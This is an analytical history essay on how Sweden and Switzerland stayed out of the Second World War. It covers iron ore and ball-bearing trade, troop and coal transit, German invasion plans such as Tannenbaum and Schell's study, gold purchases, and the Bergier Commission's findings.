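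A German naval study from around the turn of 1939–1940 suggested that a landing in Sweden might be worth considering if political and economic pressure failed and Germany's supply of vital raw materials was in danger. It favoured the south-west coast between Halmstad and Landskrona, because the Swedes would be expecting an attack on the south coast. The Swedish historian Gemzell found the unsigned six-page paper in the naval archives and discusses it in *Tysk militär planläggning under det andra världskriget* ("German military planning during the Second World War").

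Packard (1989), in *The European Neutrals in World War II*, says the German plan for Norway and Denmark originally included Sweden. Gemzell finds no link between the naval paper and the planning against Norway, which had just begun. The paper was very preliminary, and the situation it described never arose, because Sweden kept supplying ore.

### How much Germany depended on the ore

The table gives Germany's imports of Swedish ore. The gross tonnages come from *German Iron Statistics*, a page on Panzerworld, a website about German armour. The figures for iron content come from Fritz, except those for 1938, which follow Golson.

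| Year | Swedish ore (million tons) | Iron in that ore (million tons) | Share of Germany's total supply, by iron content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 39% |
| 1939 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 1940 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 40% |
| 1941 | 9.3 | 5.0 | 27% |
| 1942 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| 1943 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 1944 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 24% |

Sweden sent Germany slightly more ore in 1943 than in 1939, but its share of the German supply fell by a third because Germany had captured the mines of Lorraine and Luxembourg in 1940 and was also getting more ore from its own mines.

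These shares understate how useful the Swedish ore was. It contained 53 to 63 per cent iron in the war years, on the table's figures, while German ore contained about 30 per cent. Fritz estimates that the richer ore saved Germany two million tons of coal a year, along with furnace capacity and labour, all of which were scarce. Some Swedish grades were also low in phosphorus, and German steelmakers needed these for high-quality steel and armaments. Officials described them as irreplaceable.

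The ore was cheap as well. Golson cites a German industry study from the mid-1930s that put the cost of a ton of pig iron at about 42 Reichsmarks with Swedish ore, before tax, and 97 with German ore. He calculates from this that Germany may have saved up to 1.9 billion Reichsmarks during the war. This is an upper limit because it assumes Germany would have replaced all the Swedish ore at the high domestic cost.

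People were already arguing about the ore's importance when the war began. De Geer (1939), in *The Importance of Sweden's Iron-Ore in the Present War*, called the common view of its importance exaggerated. He was a mining engineer, but he also sat in the Swedish parliament and had good reason to play down a resource that foreign armies might seize.

In the 1960s, historians began debating how much Germany had depended on Swedish iron ore. Karlbom argued in *Sweden's iron ore exports to Germany, 1933-1944* (1965) that it had depended heavily on the ore. Jörg-Johannes Jäger criticised Karlbom's approach, and Alan Milward argued in 1967 that Sweden could not have stopped the war by withholding the ore. Fritz supported Milward in a 1974 book and showed that Swedish ore was becoming less important to the German steel industry.

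How much Germany needed Swedish ore depended on the stage of the war. German ore imports from France fell from 5.1 million tons in 1938 to 0.3 million in 1940, so a Swedish embargo between the outbreak of war and the capture of Lorraine would have hurt Germany badly, as the British Ministry of Economic Warfare believed at the time. After that, Milward is probably right that Germany could have kept fighting for a good while without Swedish ore. The main reason for doubt is that captured French ore could not replace the special Swedish grades.

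A Swedish embargo would have hurt Germany most in the winter of 1939–1940, but that was also when it would have been most dangerous for Sweden. Germany had no Soviet front, and its army was waiting for the western offensive to begin, so it had troops available to attack Sweden.

### Prices, credit and coal

Sweden negotiated trade agreements with both sides, usually a year at a time. It negotiated first with the side it thought stronger, then took the result to the other. In December 1939 it started with Britain and promised to keep its exports to Germany at or below their 1938 value. Sweden broke this promise after Germany occupied Norway. Its exports to Germany and German-controlled territory rose from 361 million kronor in 1938 to 1,151 million in 1941.

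Germany used its stronger position to raise its prices. Fritz's index shows that by August 1941 Sweden was paying more than twice the 1938 price for German coal and coke, while its own ore sold for 1 per cent less than in 1938.

The quantities traded do not look like tribute, even though these prices do. Golson finds that Sweden imported more from the German bloc than it exported there in every year of the war. Even at 1938 prices, Sweden's imports from the bloc between 1939 and 1944 were worth 4.6 billion kronor, and its exports 3.6 billion. Germany could have demanded more ore, since Sweden had lost its British customers. Golson estimates that Sweden could have raised its ore exports to the German bloc by 73 per cent, and he takes its failure to do so as a sign of restraint. Fritz describes Swedish officials as eager to deliver, because ore paid for coal. Both may be right if Sweden was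 trying to sell only enough to pay for its imports.

German deliveries fell when Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, and Sweden had to offer about 200 million kronor in credit to keep the trade going. Germany seems to have used a little over half of it. As the war turned against Germany, Sweden became less willing to lend and got its money back in gold.

### Ball bearings for both sides

Aircraft engines, tanks and guns need ball bearings, and the Swedish company SKF and its foreign subsidiaries dominated European production of the best ones. SKF's direct exports to Germany rose from 2,395 tons in 1938 to 6,129 tons in 1943.

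Germany got far more bearings from VKF, an SKF subsidiary with factories at Schweinfurt in Bavaria, than from Sweden. In 1942 VKF made bearings worth 249 million kronor, while SKF's exports from Sweden were worth 33 million. Together they accounted for 59 per cent of the German supply. Golson writes in one place that an embargo would probably have changed the course of the war, and in another that it would only have slowed the war effort. The second view fits the figures better, because an embargo would have left the Schweinfurt factories open, although they would gradually have run short of Swedish machines and steel.

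Britain was also short of bearings, and at times hundreds of tanks and up to a tenth of its aircraft production were waiting for Swedish ones. Sweden let Britain collect them and did not ask Germany for consent. In January 1941 Norwegian ships under British direction slipped through the German blockade with 18,800 tons of iron, steel, bearings and machine tools. In a second attempt in the spring of 1942, fewer than 5,000 of some 19,000 tons reached Britain. Britain tried again with fast motor gun boats in the winter of 1943–1944.

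From 1942, aircraft carried the most urgent goods between Sweden and Britain. They made 174 round trips that year and 727 in 1944, when they brought out 448 tons of cargo.

Golson estimates that Sweden supplied about 15 per cent of Britain's bearings during the war. This is probably too high, because he assumes that the motor gun boats brought back at least 24,000 tons in six return voyages, which seems implausible for such small vessels. No cargo list survives for them. But the British official in charge of bearings wrote in March 1943 that getting more from Sweden was of the gravest importance, so even a much smaller quantity may have mattered.

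SKF charged Britain about a third less than Germany for the same goods in 1942. Nobody knows why, because the company's archives no longer exist. The Allies paid Sweden partly in oil, which Germany could not supply in sufficient quantity. Sweden therefore risked losing this oil if it gave in to Germany completely, and Britain had a reason to tolerate Sweden's trade with Germany.

### Letting German soldiers through

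Apart from ore, Sweden's most useful asset was its railways, which connected Germany with its troops in Norway. During the fighting there, Germany demanded the right to send munitions across Sweden. The Swedish government refused but allowed vehicles and "other equipment", according to the Swedish railway museum's page *1941 the Krylbo explosion*.

Sweden gave in to German pressure for transit after the Norwegian army surrendered. On 5 July 1940 the Swedish Foreign Ministry (1940) announced that goods of every kind could cross the country and that German military personnel, mainly soldiers on leave, could travel on special trains. It justified this on the grounds that the fighting in Norway had ended. The argument was weak, because Germany was still at war with Britain and the 1907 ban on moving troops and munitions across neutral territory still applied.

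Estimates of how many soldiers used the trains differ greatly. The US National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets* gives about 250,000 trips, but a widely quoted figure is more than two million. A newspaper report, Press' *German Traffic Across Sweden* (1943), mentions 20 trainloads of troops a week coming from Norway. At that rate, about 3,200 trains would have run in the three years that the agreement lasted. The lower figure would mean fewer than 80 men per train, even if nobody travelled back to Norway. The traffic may have been lighter in some months, but the higher figure is much more plausible.

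In June 1941 Germany asked Sweden to let the 15,000 men of the Engelbrecht Division cross its territory from Norway to Finland, where they would fight the Soviet Union. The government could not treat armed troops bound for a front as soldiers on leave. The request caused a serious political crisis in Stockholm, but the government agreed to it. The Swedish navy also escorted German convoys in the Baltic.

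Sweden lowered its positional value by allowing this traffic, which gave Germany much of what it could have gained by holding Swedish territory. Sweden risked less than Belgium would have by letting the Germans through in 1914, because no Allied army could reach Sweden.

The Germans also asked to use Swedish telegraph lines to communicate with their forces in Norway and Finland. Sweden readily agreed, and its mathematicians broke the codes. The government could then follow German troop movements near its borders, which helped it judge how seriously to take a threat. Paolo Pozzato and Martin Samuels describe this in an article in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Contemporanea* (2022). The Germans did not begin to suspect the codebreaking until 1942.

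### Taking the concessions back

Swedish officials started to doubt a German victory well before they changed their policy. In March 1942 Ragnar Kumlin, who headed the foreign ministry's political department, concluded that Germany could no longer defeat the Soviet Union. But Sweden kept the transit agreement for more than a year after that, until after the German defeats at Stalingrad and in North Africa.

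The government told Berlin in the summer of 1943 that the military traffic would have to stop, and it ended in August. Sweden prepared for a violent reaction. It began secret reconnaissance flights over the Baltic on 28 July, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, and called up 300,000 reservists in August, but Germany did not attack.

Sweden then cut its exports. In September 1943 it signed an agreement with Britain and the United States that restored the 1938 limits and tightened some of them. Ore deliveries for 1944 were to fall from 10 million tons to 7 million. Germany retaliated by sending less fuel and food, but it accepted the cut in ore because it would still get all the low-phosphorus grades.

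The Allies wanted SKF to stop selling bearings to Germany. The Swedish government refused to break its agreement with Germany, so the Allies went directly to the company. SKF agreed to restrict its deliveries sharply from April to October 1944 in return for 22 million kronor in cash and other benefits, including compensation for the bombing of Schweinfurt. Direct exports of bearings fell to 1,016 tons that year. But Sweden made up for this by sending Germany more machinery and 20,820 tons of ball-bearing steel, up from 12,520 tons in 1943. Fritz says the Allies knew nothing about these extra exports.

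Exports to Germany stopped in the autumn of 1944. By then Hitler feared that Sweden would join the Allies. He gave this as a reason for holding on to Estonia and later Courland, in western Latvia, when his generals wanted to withdraw.

### What an invasion would have cost

In February 1940 the German general staff estimated that Sweden could field about 400,000 men. They were partly well equipped, but their training had been short, and the staff thought they lacked enthusiasm for defending their country. The staff judged the army able to defend Sweden against an enemy that was not much stronger, and expected it to improve considerably during the year. The mobilised units were mostly in the north because of the war in Finland, far from the southern coast where the Germans could land most easily.

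Sweden rearmed quickly after that. Firms such as Volvo, Husqvarna and Ericsson began to make military equipment, and Bofors increased its output of artillery. The army fortified the border with Norway and trained for forest and guerrilla fighting. The high command arranged for units to fight on if an invader knocked out the central leadership.

An invasion might also have cut off the ore supply. Packard reports that Sweden warned Germany it would destroy its own ore-processing facilities at once if attacked. The northern mines and the ore railway ran on hydroelectric power, so wrecking the power stations would have stopped both. If Germany believed the threat, it had little reason to invade for ore that Sweden was willing to sell.

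In February 1942, the Swedes feared that they would be Germany's next target. *Swedes Prepare*, a report from London in Papers Past, describes reservists moving to the frontier east of Trondheim and plans to destroy the iron mines. It adds that Sweden was making no secret of these preparations, although it knew that it could not defeat a large German attack.

The most detailed German plan to attack Sweden dates from early 1943. Hitler had become convinced that the Allies would land in northern Norway, and claimed to have proof that they had promised Narvik to Sweden in return for its help. The army command in Norway told General Adolf von Schell to plan the attack on the assumption that Allied troops had landed there and were advancing on Kiruna.

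Schell delivered his study on 31 March. Forests, lakes and mountains would confine his troops to a few roads, so he expected to break through one defensive line after another instead of going around them. The main force would advance from the Trondheim area through Östersund to the Gulf of Bothnia, cutting northern Sweden off from the south, while paratroopers seized key points ahead of it. Rudolf Bamler, the chief of staff in Norway, thought the operation would need about a dozen divisions.

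Germany did not have the troops to spare. According to Ziemke's *The German Northern Theater of Operations 1940-1945* (1959), Germany had more than half a million men in Norway and Finland, but they were guarding a long coast or facing the Soviet army. Schell's 25th Panzer Division had only 62 tanks in March, all of them obsolete. It had received better ones by June, but on 21 August it was ordered to France, and the high command never replaced it.

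Historians disagree about whether this was a serious plan. Walther Hubatsch saw it as a staff exercise, while Jan Linder thinks Hitler meant to invade until the German offensive at Kursk failed that summer. Pozzato and Samuels take a middle position, which fits the evidence best. They think the Germans drew up the plan in case of an Allied landing, which they feared, but lacked the forces to carry it out.

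### Deterrence, trade and luck

Packard gives Sweden's rearmament a major part in Germany's decision to leave the country alone, but this is hard to accept for the first half of the war. As late as mid-1942, the German high command thought Sweden would hold out for little more than two weeks, and the more cautious military attaché in Stockholm gave it only three months. That prospect would not have deterred a government that had attacked France and the Soviet Union. By 1943, though, Germany was so short of troops that even a moderately strong Swedish army mattered a good deal.

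Trade is the better explanation for 1940 and 1941. Germany was already getting Sweden's ore, and after July 1940 it could use Sweden's railways too. The demolition threat added to the effect of the trade by making the ore much harder to get by force.

Sweden was also lucky that the Allies never reached its territory. If Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union a few weeks later, an Allied force might have landed at Narvik in March 1940 and tried to advance to the mines. Churchill kept proposing a return to Norway from 1941 to 1943, and his military advisers rejected the idea each time. If the Allies had returned, the trade would have given Sweden little protection, because Schell's plan was written for such a landing.

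Sweden's experience in the First World War was similar. It sold ore to Germany across the Baltic, where the British surface fleet could not easily interfere. Hjalmar Hammarskjöld's government resisted British attempts to control Swedish trade, but food ran short and the government fell in March 1917. Gemzell found that German officers began a study of operations against Sweden during this crisis. A new government under Carl Swartz took office before they finished, and there is no sign that any senior officer paid attention to the study. In 1918, when Germany had good reason to avoid another enemy, Sweden agreed to send it less ore and to let the Allies use some Swedish ships.

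### Did Swedish trade prolong the war?

Critics have accused Sweden of working for the German war effort and using neutrality as an excuse to get rich. Swedish ore went into German weapons, and Swedish trains carried the soldiers occupying Norway. Golson replies in his VoxEU column that a small state in a world war had to put survival first.

This defence is strong for 1940 and 1941. If Sweden had stopped the ore exports, Germany would probably have invaded. The Swedes would have suffered an occupation, and Germany might have restored the supply within a year or two. Britain would also have lost its supply of Swedish ball bearings. Neutrality also allowed Sweden to take in refugees, including more than 7,000 Jews who escaped from Denmark in October 1943.

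The defence is weaker for the last two years of the trade. Ore deliveries reached their wartime peak in 1943, when the danger of invasion was falling, and the extra ball-bearing steel went to Germany in 1944, after the panzer division had left Norway. Sweden still needed German coal, which the Allies could not replace, but by then it was trading mainly to protect jobs and living standards. When the chief German negotiator complained about the cuts in the autumn of 1944, the Swedish foreign minister told him that Sweden had put its own interests first throughout the war and was still doing so.

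## Switzerland, surrounded but not invaded

Sweden could still get a few cargoes out to Britain after April 1940, but Switzerland had no coast, and once France fell in June 1940 the Axis controlled nearly all the land around it. Germany lay to the north, annexed Austria to the east, Italy to the south and German-occupied France to the west. The only gap was in the south-west, around Geneva, where Switzerland bordered the unoccupied part of France. Axis troops closed it in November 1942.

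The German army was well placed to attack. In mid-June its tanks reached Pontarlier, a French town near the Swiss border. The historian Maissen (2017) notes in *Weshalb blieb die Schweiz im Zweiten Weltkrieg verschont?* ("Why was Switzerland spared in the Second World War?") that the Swiss had barely fortified this part of the border, because they expected the Germans to cross the Rhine. Switzerland had 24 reconnaissance tanks and 90 modern fighters. Germany had used 2,500 tanks and 3,500 aircraft in the western campaign, and well over half were still fit for action. Maissen concludes that Switzerland would have been easy to conquer that summer.

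### The Tannenbaum plans

Captain Otto Wilhelm von Menges of the German army high command submitted a first invasion plan on 26 June 1940, the day after the fighting in France ended. According to Automatic Ballpoint's *Operation Tannenbaum, Part II* (2010), a post on a history blog, he assigned the attack to the 12th Army under Wilhelm List, part of Wilhelm von Leeb's Army Group C. Leeb inspected the invasion routes himself. The planners wanted to capture the arms industry around Solothurn and take the railways intact. Halder, the army's chief of staff, later recalled constantly hearing of Hitler's rage against Switzerland and thinking it might lead to an order at any minute.

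Staff officers revised the plan until October and named it Tannenbaum ("fir tree"). An early version called for 21 German divisions, but the October version called for only 11, a figure that Now I Know's *Hitler’s Plan to Invade Switzerland* also gives. Italy would have attacked from the south. Everything Everywhere's *Operation Tannenbaum*, another popular account, puts the Italian force at 15 divisions and the whole force at up to half a million men. Germany, Italy and Vichy France would then have divided the country by language.

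A German army study of October 1940 assumed that the Swiss would surrender quickly, according to *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002). This was the final report of the Independent Commission of Experts, known as the Bergier Commission, which Switzerland appointed in 1996 to investigate its wartime record. The commission thinks the German assumption may well have been wrong.

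Hitler never ordered an attack on Switzerland and never explained why. He issued formal directives for the invasions of the Netherlands and Norway, but none for Switzerland. According to Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion*, the German historian Stefan Schäfer found plans for a surprise attack at the start of 1941. The plans are weak evidence that Germany had decided to attack, because general staffs prepare many operations that nobody orders. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit* notes that experts still disagree about whether and when Germany meant to attack.

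Any explanation of why Switzerland survived has to account for the summer and autumn of 1940, when Germany had more than a hundred divisions, was not yet fighting the Soviet Union and had no enemy army left to fight in western Europe.

### The redoubt and the tunnels

On 8 May 1945 General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander-in-chief, declared that the army had saved the country from war and occupation. Many of the men who had served believed this too, and Packard considers Swiss rearmament a major factor in Germany's decision not to invade.

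Switzerland had about 450,000 men under arms in the early summer of 1940. After France fell, Guisan could not hold a front around the whole country. On 25 July he gathered his senior officers on the Rütli, the lakeside meadow where, according to legend, the Swiss Confederation began, and told them the army would fall back to a redoubt in the Alps. The main fortresses, at Saint-Maurice, the Gotthard and Sargans, guarded the routes across the mountains. An invader could take the cities and most of the population without breaking into the redoubt, but would have to fight for the passes.

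The redoubt can hardly have deterred Germany in 1940, because it barely existed. The fortifications took years to build. Between July and October the army shrank to about 150,000 men, as Switzerland sent soldiers back to their jobs. A report of 13 August found that three-quarters of the troops no longer believed they would get an order to fight if Germany attacked.

Guisan was also careful not to provoke Germany. After Swiss pilots in German-built Messerschmitts shot down several German aircraft that had crossed the border during the French campaign, he banned air combat even over Swiss territory.

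Germany also had an excuse to invade. Guisan, the Swiss commander, had secretly arranged with the French general staff for the two armies to cooperate if Germany invaded, and German troops found the papers at La Charité-sur-Loire in 1940. Germany made no use of them, although in 1914 it had justified its ultimatum to Belgium by citing a French advance that was not happening. A government intent on invading would probably have published the papers.

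The Swiss threat to destroy their railway tunnels was more serious than their threat of a long fight. Packard reports that Hitler knew the Swiss would destroy the Lötschberg, Simplon and Gotthard tunnels if he tried to occupy the country, much as Sweden planned to wreck its ore facilities. For two years this was largely a bluff. Preparing the demolitions was expensive, difficult and dangerous for the trains, and the railway lobby resisted it. The Swiss mined the tunnels only in the summer of 1942, and then only in part. But the Independent Commission of Experts found that the Germans seem to have believed from 1940 that the mines were already there. If they did, the threat could have helped deter an invasion even before the tunnels were mined.

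By 1943 the redoubt was much stronger and Germany was short of troops, so an invasion would have been far harder. The danger had mostly passed by then, although the Swiss could not know that. They greatly feared an attack in May 1940 and again in March 1943, but military historians now see little real threat on either occasion.

### Coal for Italy

The tunnels became much more valuable to the Axis when Italy entered the war in June 1940. According to the commission, Italy's own mines met only about a fifth of its need for coal, and three-quarters of its imported coal had until then arrived by sea. The British blockade now forced all of Italy's coal imports onto land routes, and the Swiss railways carried a large share.

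| Year | Coal carried through Switzerland to Italy (million tons) | Share of Italy's coal imports |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 1939 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1940 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 1941 | 5.8 | 51% |
| 1942 | 5.1 | 48% |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 54% |
| 1944 | 2.5 | 62% |

Up to 30 trains a day went through the Gotthard tunnel and about 12 through the Simplon. Germany could have run these trains itself if it had captured the tunnels intact, as its planners intended. If the Swiss had blown them up first, the Axis would have lost the route that carried a third of Italy's coal imports in 1940 and half in 1941. As long as the Germans believed the tunnels were mined, they could count on the transit only while Switzerland stayed neutral.

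Of the Swiss services, the coal transit best fits the timing, because the traffic grew in the same months when an invasion would have been easiest. Oddly, Switzerland never used the transit as leverage. It kept the coal moving until early 1945 and kept the transit out of its trade negotiations, even though Germany often delayed the coal it owed Switzerland.

Germany had asked Sweden to let troops cross its territory, but it did not ask Switzerland because it could move them through Austria and France. The Swiss did carry more than 180,000 Italian workers to Germany between April 1941 and May 1943. The 1907 rules also allowed private firms to send weapons through neutral territory, and Swiss officials checked the wagons so loosely that nobody can be sure what some of them contained. They made only one systematic search, at Muttenz near Basel in July 1941 after a British complaint, and found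 nothing.

After Germany occupied northern Italy in September 1943, German trains began taking plundered raw materials, machinery and food north. For a year these cargoes made up about half of the northbound goods traffic through Switzerland. Swiss officials wanted to stop the loot without stopping normal trade, so they adopted the crude rule of sending back used goods and letting new ones through.

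### Arms, credit and gold

Switzerland signed a new trade agreement with Germany on 9 August 1940, about six weeks after Menges's first draft. Under it Germany was to deliver 870,000 tons of coal, and the Swiss granted a credit of 150 million francs.

The credit was necessary because the two countries settled their trade through a clearing account. Swiss importers paid francs into the account, and Swiss exporters drew their money from it. When Germany bought more than the account could cover, the Swiss government lent Germany the difference. By 1945 Germany owed nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP, according to Golson's column for VoxEU.

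This debt arose partly because Germany had to pay for Swiss financial and other services, as well as goods, through the clearing system. Golson (2014), in *Swiss Trade with the Allies and the Axis Powers*, finds that Switzerland imported more goods from Germany than it exported there, and that Germany paid higher prices for Swiss products.

Switzerland supplied a small part of Germany's arms. The commission estimates that it provided about 1 per cent of finished armaments and around 3 per cent of machine tools and aluminium. A German memorandum of June 1943 put the Swiss share of war material at only 0.05 per cent. But some Swiss products were harder to replace. Switzerland probably supplied more than 10 per cent of the time fuses for anti-aircraft weapons, and German makers of tank and aircraft engines needed Swiss machines to finish their gear wheels.

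Switzerland also promised Germany thousands of workers but let only 1,800 go. Golson thinks the promise itself helped dissuade Germany from invading. The promise may have improved relations, but even several thousand workers would have been a minor gain for a country that was bringing in forced labour from all over Europe.

Swiss francs were useful to Germany because foreign sellers often refused marks but accepted francs, the one freely convertible currency Germany could still get. Germany sold gold to the Swiss National Bank and used the francs to buy tungsten from Spain and Portugal and oil from Romania. During the war the bank bought German gold worth 1,231 million francs, and Swiss commercial banks bought another 101 million francs' worth. Much of this gold was looted. Germany had seized 1,582 million francs' worth from the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Just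 under 120 kilograms of the gold that reached Switzerland had been taken from Holocaust victims by the SS.

A German occupation would have destroyed the value of this service, because foreign sellers would have had little more reason to accept francs than marks. In November 1940 Emil Puhl, vice-president of the German central bank, called the franc's convertibility a reason for leaving Switzerland free. An economist at the Bank for International Settlements passed on his view, which reached the Swiss government. Puhl had no say over invasions, but his statement is rare German evidence from 1940 linking a Swiss service to Swiss independence.

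The gold sales came too late to have protected Switzerland in 1940. The Swiss National Bank bought only 27 million francs' worth of gold from Germany between March and May of that year, and in July it sold some gold to Germany. Its large purchases began in the last quarter of 1941, when the German army was deep inside the Soviet Union.

By 1943 Hitler was paying some attention to Swiss trade. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Keitel wanted to withhold raw materials from Switzerland until it delivered more. Hitler sided with more cautious ministries because he thought that in an open trade war the Swiss would find other suppliers through Italy. His decision shows that he did not want to lose the Swiss deliveries, although the dispute was about trade pressure rather than invasion.

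Maissen doubts that such calculations could protect anyone from Hitler. The Nazi regime killed millions of people whose labour it could have used, and in the autumn of 1944 it overthrew the government of Hungary, its own ally. Hungary is an imperfect comparison, because its government was trying to leave the war as the Soviet army approached. Germany had good reason to fear losing Hungary to the enemy, a fear it did not have about Switzerland in 1940.

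### What the Allies gained

The German counter-blockade let Britain and the United States import little from Switzerland, though early in the war Swiss firms smuggled watchmakers' jewels to them by post for use in detonators and aircraft. Golson finds that Switzerland gave the Allies favourable terms of trade, especially after 1943. The Swiss National Bank also bought more gold from the Allies than from Germany, a net 1,529 million francs from the United States and 669 million from Britain. The Allies had a legal right to sell this gold.

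The Allies valued Switzerland as a place to gather intelligence and as a protecting power, a neutral state that looks after a belligerent's citizens and prisoners in an enemy country. Switzerland represented Britain and the United States in Germany, and Germany in both countries. The International Committee of the Red Cross, based in Geneva, also helped Allied prisoners. Towards the end of the war, Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, advised against pressing the Swiss too hard over trade, partly because their neutrality was so useful.

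These services helped Switzerland keep trading with Germany without breaking completely with the Allies. They had little to do with Hitler's decision in 1940. Britain then held few German prisoners, and the United States looked after British interests in Germany until it entered the war in December 1941.

### A country Germany did not need to cross

Germany spared Switzerland in the summer of 1940 more because the country's location had little military value than because of any services the Swiss provided. Germany had already beaten France by going through Belgium and Luxembourg, and it had captured a long Atlantic coast and French airfields much closer to Britain than any in Switzerland. It also had little need to occupy Switzerland to keep the Allies out, since no Allied army could reach the Swiss border before August 1944.

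Schäfer argues that the French armistice of 22 June saved Switzerland. He thinks Germany would have marched through Switzerland to reach southern France and the Mediterranean if France had fought on. Germany may have intended this, but its troops had already reached Lyon without crossing Swiss territory, so a longer French campaign would have made an invasion of Switzerland more likely but not necessary.

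Maissen calls Switzerland a Denmark in a better strategic position. As long as the Danes cooperated, Germany let them keep their army, parliament and even formal neutrality until 1943. Germany could have accepted much the same cooperation without occupying the country, but it needed Danish territory to secure the way to Norway.

Hitler's larger plans also help explain why he did not invade Switzerland, but they are not a sufficient explanation. He hoped to defeat Britain in the summer of 1940, and from September he turned increasingly towards the Soviet Union. Yet the fight against Britain that summer occupied the air force and navy while most of the army was idle, so Germany could have spared 11 divisions. In April 1941, with the attack on the Soviet Union only weeks away, Hitler still found the troops to conquer Yugoslavia and Greece. A coup had just brought down Yugoslavia's pro-German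 government and British troops had landed in Greece, whereas Switzerland never gave him a comparably urgent reason to invade.

Hitler did not spare Switzerland out of goodwill. In June 1941 he told Mussolini at the Brenner Pass that the Swiss were the most repulsive and wretched people and state. He and many other Nazis also expected Switzerland to submit eventually of its own accord, so they lost little by waiting. If Germany had won the war, Switzerland would probably have lost its independence without a battle.

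In the inequality, V was small and p was close to zero, so even moderate losses from invading and moderate benefits from Swiss neutrality were enough to make an attack a poor choice. It is therefore difficult to say how much each contributed. The tunnels were probably the strongest deterrent, since an invasion would have put them at risk just when Italy came to depend on them.

### The defended flank of 1914–1918

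Swiss territory was more useful to an invader in 1914 than in the second war, because it offered a southern route around the French fortresses. The German planner Schlieffen rejected that route partly because of the Swiss army. This is better evidence for deterrence than anything from the second war, because Schlieffen was choosing between real alternatives.

Legal recognition made less difference. *Swiss Neutrality Examined* lists long recognition in international law among the reasons Swiss neutrality has lasted, along with armed deterrence and the country's value as a safe haven. But the same kind of recognition had not protected Belgium.

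Once the Western Front had settled into trenches, its southern end lay at the Swiss border. Switzerland had mobilised more than 200,000 men in August 1914, and as long as they guarded the frontier, neither France nor Germany had to use its own troops to extend its line into the mountains. If either had attacked, it would have had to fight the Swiss army across the Jura, and the other could have come to Switzerland's aid.

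Each side still had to consider what to do if the other came through Switzerland. In the winter of 1916–1917 the French general Ferdinand Foch worked on Plan H, for Helvetia, under which French troops would enter Switzerland to meet a German advance. German officers also studied operations on Swiss soil. As with the plans for Zeeland, much depended on p, which Switzerland could keep low only if both sides believed it would resist either of them.

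Kreis, in *Switzerland as a neutral state during the Second World War*, treats internal cohesion and the interests of the great powers as the two foundations of Swiss neutrality. Cohesion was fragile in the First World War. German-speaking Swiss tended to sympathise with Germany and French-speaking Swiss with France, and the Swiss federal administration acknowledges that politicians and officers made this worse by disregarding neutrality. Two staff officers passed confidential bulletins to the German and Austrian attachés. In 1917 the foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, resigned after trying to help arrange a separate peace between Germany and Russia.

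Trade helped repair relations with the Allies. From 1915, a Swiss company modelled on the Netherlands Oversea Trust guaranteed that goods imported through Allied territory would not go on to Germany. Germany, which supplied much of Switzerland's coal, kept its own controls on what the Swiss did with German goods.

### What the Bergier Commission concluded

Switzerland set up the commission after widespread foreign criticism over looted gold and the unclaimed bank accounts of Holocaust victims. Its members came from several countries, and parliament gave them access to company archives that historians normally could not use.

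The commission did not accept that the bank had bought the gold in order to keep Switzerland safe. Ernst Weber, who chaired the Swiss National Bank's governing board, forwarded the letter containing Puhl's remark in November 1940, but his covering letter did not mention protection from Germany. The bank's directors made that argument only after the war, especially while preparing for talks with the Allies in Washington in 1946. The commission allowed that the purchases may have made Switzerland safer, but pointed out that the bank treated them as routine business and so gave up the chance to use them in bargaining.

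On trade, the commission accepted that a surrounded industrial country had to deal with the Axis. But it objected to how far Switzerland went and found that state credits for war purchases and careless checks on arms in transit had breached the law of neutrality. It found no evidence that Swiss deliveries or finance had prolonged the war. It attributed Switzerland's survival mainly to the Allies' fighting and to good luck. It most strongly criticized Switzerland for turning back refugees, many of them Jewish, at the border when officials already knew what awaited them.

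The economic historian Philippe Marguerat and the economist Jean-Christian Lambelet defended the gold purchases, arguing that the bank needed gold coins to sell on the market, which would hold down the price of gold and help keep the currency stable. The commission replied that a central bank that buys gold puts more money into circulation, which tends to push prices up. The Swiss government had to sell bonds and take over some of the gold to limit this effect. The commission's argument is more convincing on inflation, but the bank may have believed that larger reserves would support confidence in the franc.

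Other critics objected that the commission had played down the danger, a complaint NYU Journalism attributes to right-wing politicians. Swissinfo's *Coming to terms with a tarnished wartime record* describes the findings as still hotly disputed ten years later. The complaint is partly fair for 1940, when no Swiss minister could know that Hitler would leave the country alone. But even then some of the people in charge were fairly confident. Heinrich Homberger, a leading trade negotiator, said in March 1941 that Germany was interested in Switzerland only as a free and willing partner. The danger is an even weaker excuse for the later gold purchases, because the bank went on buying large amounts throughout 1943, when Germany was retreating in the east.

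### Shortages and bombs

Switzerland depended heavily on Germany throughout the war. It had almost no coal of its own. It sold Germany electricity from its Alpine power stations, but a Swiss minister calculated after the war that keeping all of it at home would have replaced only 8 per cent of the coal Switzerland imported from Germany. Switzerland also normally imported about half its food. Farmers doubled the area under crops by 1943, and rationing kept the population adequately fed, but real wages fell by about a sixth between the start of the war and 1942.

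The war also reached Switzerland from the air. On 1 April 1944 American bombers mistook Schaffhausen for a German target and killed 40 people. The town lies north of the Rhine, with German territory on most sides. Allied aircraft hit several other Swiss towns by mistake, including Basel and Zurich in March 1945. The United States paid $4 million in 1944 and another $14.4 million later for the damage its aircraft had done in Switzerland.

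## Other neutral states as a test of the explanation

An explanation drawn from five countries near Germany should also hold for other neutral states, including some occupied by powers other than Germany. According to Packard, Europe had more than thirty independent states when war began in 1939, and by the end of 1941 only Sweden, Switzerland, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Ireland were still at peace. Britain took part in occupying neutral Greece in the First World War and Iceland, Iran and Portuguese Timor in the Second. The Soviet Union took the three Baltic states.

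### Greece: an invitation from half a government

In the autumn of 1915, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria were about to attack Serbia. British and French troops could best reach Serbia through the Greek port of Salonika. Greece was allied with Serbia, but its leaders disagreed about the war. The prime minister, Eleutherios Venizelos, expected the Allies to win and agreed to let their troops land. King Constantine expected a German victory and forced Venizelos to resign on 5 October, the day the first troops came ashore (Hassiotis 2014, *Greece*).

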